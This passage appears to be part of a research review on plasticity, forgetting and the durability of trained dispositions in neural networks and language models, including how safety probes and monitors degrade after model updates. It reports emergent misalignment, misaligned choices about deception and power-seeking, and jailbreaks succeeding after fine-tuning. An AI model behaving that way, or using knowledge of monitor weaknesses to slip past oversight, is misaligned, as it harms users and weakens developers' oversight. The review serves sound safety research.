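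Isometry-based methods aim to keep a layer from stretching some signals and shrinking others. A matrix is an isometry if it preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Rosseau and colleagues add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix. This penalty can revive dead units because it depends on the weights, not the activations. Suppose two units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and both inputs are always 1. The second unit's sum is −0.2, so it is dead. The penalty's gradient for its weights is (−3.2, 0), and a step of size 0.1 changes them to (−0.48, 0.6). The sum is now 0.12, so the unit can learn again.

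Their optimiser, AdamO, applies this penalty separately from Adam's usual update. It took a few percent more time and used 4 to 5 percent more memory. In a series of small Atari-style games, networks trained the standard way gradually stopped learning, while those trained with AdamO performed consistently through 20 cycles.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, apply a similar idea only when new data arrive. They replace each weight matrix with the nearest isometry, W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1 becomes the identity matrix. The squared changes in its entries add up to 4.81, compared with an average of about 11 for replacement by a random rotation. The procedure adds less than 1 percent to training time. In most of their image experiments, it did better than the alternatives and caused little or no immediate drop in accuracy,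 while a full reset caused a sharp drop.

Methods that reset individual units did poorly in these experiments, which partly conflicts with what Dohare and colleagues found. This may be because unit resets mainly restore trainability, while warm-started networks often have trouble generalising. Some of the networks were also transformers, where dead units tend to be rarer.

Han and colleagues also pretrained a language model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained it on a mixture of that text and other web pages. The longer the model had trained on Wikipedia past its best checkpoint, the worse it did on the mixture. Resetting the model completely worked even worse than leaving it alone, because it destroyed knowledge that was still useful. FIRE did better than either a full reset or no reset.

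In all these tests, the old data remained available for training, so a network could relearn whatever the procedure had damaged. Han and colleagues did not test how much knowledge a network would keep without the old data.

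## Does plasticity make what a network has learned unstable?

Plasticity is a network's capacity to change, and a network that has it will not necessarily lose what it has learned. Whether a given behaviour changes depends on what later training rewards and penalises, and on which weights it shares with other behaviours.

### Two equally plastic weights

A model has two weights and the output ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In its training data, x₁ is always 1, x₂ is always 0, and the correct output is 1. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², which depends on w₁ but not w₂. If both weights equal 1 when the loss levels off, the model also outputs 1 for the input (0, 1), which never appears in training.

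The weights are equally plastic, because a gradient of a given size would move either one the same distance. The table shows what happens to them during several kinds of further training at a learning rate of 0.1. The new data in the last two rows have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 1.

| Further training | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, no noise | 1 | 1 |
| Old data for 10,000 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each weight at every step | Typically within 0.02 of 1 | Typically about 1 away from its old value |
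| Old data for 1,000 steps, with weight decay of strength 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| New data only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old and new data together | 1 | 0 |

With noise, w₂ drifts because training on this loss corrects only changes in w₁. The loss stays almost constant, so someone watching it would not notice that the network's output for the input (0, 1) had changed from 1 to 0 or 2.

A less obvious risk, shown in the last two rows, is that protecting tested behaviour can make untested behaviour less stable. On the new data, the model initially outputs 2, so its weights have to shrink by 1 in total. Training on the new data alone splits this change equally between the weights. Adding the old data keeps w₁ fixed, so w₂ has to change by the full amount, and the untested answer moves twice as far.

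But untested behaviour doesn't have to change. Without noise or new data, w₂ stays where it is. The input (3, 0) is also absent from the training data, but the network's answer to it depends only on w₁, which the loss constrains. In a large network, most untested inputs probably use many weights that training constrains, which gives them some protection.

If the data constrained only the sum w₁ + w₂, the two weights could swap values without changing the output. Similarly, in Wilam's code model, the neurons that responded most kept changing while predictions at grammar positions stayed about equally good. In the curve-fitting experiments with label noise, however, the answers on the training points stayed correct while the answers between them changed.

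### Drift as a by-product

Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of balancing stability and plasticity. In the brain, synapses keep disappearing and forming even when an animal is learning nothing, which would gradually erase what it knows. Learning new tasks also disturbs connections that old tasks use. They propose that further plasticity repairs the damage. The repair restores performance but not necessarily the old connections, so the representation changes.

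Some evidence from animals fits this account. Drift slows with age, as do synaptic turnover and plasticity. It speeds up when mice return to the same environment more often. In zebra finches, activity in a brain region that controls song drifts more when the birds practise than when they perform.

The evidence is mixed on whether new learning speeds up drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Pashakhanloo in which new tasks made old representations drift faster in artificial networks. But Elyasaf and colleagues found that exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of an older representation. Their experiment had no clear measure of performance, so it can't show whether the mice still knew the older environment as well as before.

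Van der Veldt and colleagues also sorted continual-learning methods by whether they permit drift.

| Method | What it does | Relation to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific components | Freezes or separates the parts that learned each task | Prevents it |
| Parameter regularisation, such as EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks | Counteracts it |
| Orthogonal optimisation | Limits updates to directions that don't interfere with old tasks | Allows it |
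| Replay and functional regularisation | Keep checking the network's answers on old tasks | Allow it |
| Resetting weights or adding noise | Preserves the ability to learn | Could cause it, if another method prevents forgetting |

The image-classification experiments on 20 successive tasks agree with this table, since EWC almost froze the first task's representation while replay let it drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues interpret drift with steady performance as a sign that something is maintaining the old behaviour, but they don't claim that drift makes any of these methods work. If the maintenance stops, the same plasticity can cause forgetting.

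### The case for holding weights still

An important weakness of replay is that someone has to know what to replay. Freezing weights avoids this. In the two-weight model, freezing w₂ keeps the output for (0, 1) at exactly 1, even if nobody has thought to test that input. Freezing a layer and everything before it also keeps that layer's activations the same, so probes fitted to it keep working.

Freezing weights leaves the network less room to learn. With w₂ frozen at 1, the new data require w₁ = 0 and the old data require w₁ = 1. The best compromise is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 on each. Adding a third weight that is active only on the new task removes the conflict, because setting it to −1 with w₁ = 1 fits both the old and new data. This is why some continual-learning methods freeze old components and add new ones for each task. But freezing the old weights isn't enough if the new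 components change how the network uses its old activations, as happened in Lok's enlarged language model.

Anchoring is less strict than freezing, but the usual version, EWC, may not protect untested behaviour. EWC estimates a weight's importance from gradients on the old data. The gradient for w₂ is always zero on that data, so EWC assigns it zero importance and leaves it free to move. Pulling every weight towards its old value would protect w₂, but it would also resist many harmless changes.

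Freezing weights therefore makes most sense for behaviour that must not change and is hard to test. Replay leaves the network more freedom to learn, so it suits behaviour that developers can test.

### Do language models return to their pretraining?

A disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Developers usually train dispositions during post-training, which follows pretraining and uses much less data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference in data makes dispositions fragile. They call language models "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return the models to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

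Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a compressor, since better predictions allow shorter codes. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Their theorem concerns the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a little new data D₃. It states that as D₃ grows, compression of D₂ worsens faster than compression of D₁ by a factor of about |D₁|/|D₂|. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast, ignoring constant factors.

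However, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect. A real model trains on the alignment data after most of the pretraining data, and networks often forget older data when they train on something new. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues consider its main limitation.

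Their first experiment tested resistance, the idea that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saved three checkpoints along the way, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier answers (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on later answers (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

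This result is consistent with elasticity, but the two directions used different answers. If the later answers were more varied, they would be harder for any model to predict, so the loss would be higher even without resistance.

The other experiment tested rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The lower final level is stronger evidence than a fast fall alone, because we would not expect a model to finish lower just because it had further to fall.

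But the unsafe examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment can't fully separate a return to pretrained behaviour from learning to be unsafe. Training on unrelated data would better test whether models revert without being trained to.

Rebound was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more sensitive even to random changes in their weights. This sensitivity could also explain the effect of pretraining length, since it could speed up the loss of a disposition without any pull towards pretraining.

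### Broad changes after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The two-weight model shows how a narrow task can have a wider effect. Training on (1, 1) changed the model's output for (0, 1), which was in neither dataset, because the two inputs share a weight.

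This doesn't explain why the change is so broad or why it goes in a harmful direction. One proposal is that language models learn to imitate many personas during pretraining, each with its own values and style. Training on narrow examples of bad behaviour might make a whole harmful persona more likely. If so, fine-tuning needs to teach the model very little, because it mostly changes which existing persona the model adopts.

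Repairs can also be limited to certain contexts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that later fine-tuning to remove this kind of misalignment failed to generalise beyond chat-like contexts. A developer who tested the repaired model only in conversation could miss misalignment that remained elsewhere.

### Do values from pretraining survive post-training?

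If early training has lasting effects, developers might make a model's dispositions more durable by teaching them during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

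They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Only some of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
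| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens and then preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned examples.

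The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the first model may have learned a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which post-training could target more easily. The aligned examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

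The good disposition persisted through post-training, which is evidence that it is durable, but post-training was not a very hard test. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The disposition may have survived partly because little in the later data conflicted with it.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late teaching more closely. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had a language model write short first-person reflections on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. Both then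 went through identical post-training.

The model that saw the reflections from the start followed the constitution better and chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

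In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on early reflections still cited that article, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without the reflections did not cite it at all. So some of what the model learned in pretraining survived without reinforcement, but most of the behaviour depended on post-training.

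They then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. This raised the success rate of harmful requests in one test from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2 percent. The models had the same capacity to change in both runs, and the difference was whether the new data included examples of the old behaviour.

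Adherence to the constitution also weakened during the chemistry training, although the models with early reflections kept their lead. They had started ahead, so this lead does not prove that their values were more durable. Evidence of durability would be that they lost a smaller share of what they had learned.

These studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time with the late examples and 13.2 percent with examples throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were often most robust to later harmless fine-tuning when safety data began 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that the best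 time differed between values and resistance to jailbreaks, so part of the disagreement may come from measuring different dispositions.

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used reinforcement learning in post-training, and both relied mainly on multiple-choice tests of fairly small models. Their results don't show whether early values would survive the much longer reinforcement learning that large models now receive.

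### Do probes keep working after an update?

Many safety tools depend on a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. A company might train a probe to detect harmful requests and keep using it after updating the model. If the update rotates the activations, as in the first two-unit example, the unchanged probe can fail even though the activations still encode whether a request is harmful.

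In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that call for refusal. Duan then updated the models and tested the same probes without refitting them. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

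Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, reduced probe AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43 percent, and in about 14 percent it left the AUC below 0.70. Probes for private information were affected most often, and those for requests that call for refusal were affected least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a clear decline after fine-tuning for refusals, but not a comparable one after quantisation alone.

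Most of the information had survived. In 42 tests, refitting the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, finds a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

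In other cases refitting recovers less. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed whether models kept track of which item belonged to which task in a list. Over a series of reinforcement learning checkpoints, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the information may have been lost, or it may have taken a form that a linear probe can't read.

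Information can also become easier to read as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes for truthfulness at several checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The probes' error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage, and to 0.105 after the next stage. A frozen probe may not benefit from this.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

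A probe can fail in practice even if its AUC doesn't change, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks examples. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every request, harmful or harmless, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the monitor now flags about 15 percent of harmless requests.

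Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in practice. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them also on a second dataset, with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests. The share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, yet AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

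The threshold was easy to repair. In the nine tests of the first phase, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realigning the activations with a linear map fitted by ridge regression preserved the ranking but left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A repair can therefore look successful by Duan's measure and still leave a monitor with the wrong threshold.

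### Dictionaries and steering directions

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often still work on its chat version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked nearly as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. Replacing the chat model's activations with either autoencoder's reconstructions barely changed its predictions. But the base autoencoder explained only 61 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 69 percent for the chat autoencoder. The tests excluded a small number of unusually large activations that the autoencoders could not reconstruct. Transfer failed altogether for the first version of Gemma 2B.

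Dictionaries are harder to transfer over a long stretch of pretraining. He and colleagues trained a dictionary on the final readout matrix of Pythia-160M and found that it failed on early checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint worked, but they needed many more active features, and their entries did not match across checkpoints. Training a single dictionary jointly across checkpoints, as in a crosscoder, solved both problems but required many more parameters.

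Researchers can also keep a dictionary's list of features and refit only the parts that connect it to a model. Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four base models, froze the features and their written descriptions, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With these, the shared dictionary's reconstructions were as good as those of a dictionary trained only for that model. For another model, Gemma-3, a new encoder and decoder achieved 98 percent of a dedicated dictionary's quality, while a simple linear alignment achieved 69 percent.

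Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature has the same effect in the new model. In Ognev and colleagues' original four models, features responded to similar text but had only partly similar effects on the output. A frozen dictionary of features may also miss what fine-tuning has added. These limits matter for work such as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which applied a dictionary from the GPT-4o base model to later, post-trained versions.

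Directions fixed before fine-tuning can still be useful for measuring change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) fixed a set of personality-trait directions in the base model, then used movement along them during fine-tuning to predict emergent misalignment. A harmless rotation of the representations could also cause such movement, so the monitor has to be calibrated against the model's behaviour.

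Steering requires more than probing, because adding a direction to the activations works only if later layers respond to it. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted new steering directions at each checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B and used them to push the model from wrong answers towards right ones. Even with the correct answer supplied, steering fixed 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. So a refitted direction can still fail if the rest of the network can't yet use it.

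There is less evidence on whether an old steering direction keeps working. The nearest comparison is *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which used a linear map to move steering directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The directions were meant to make the model answer in a particular language, and they transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.
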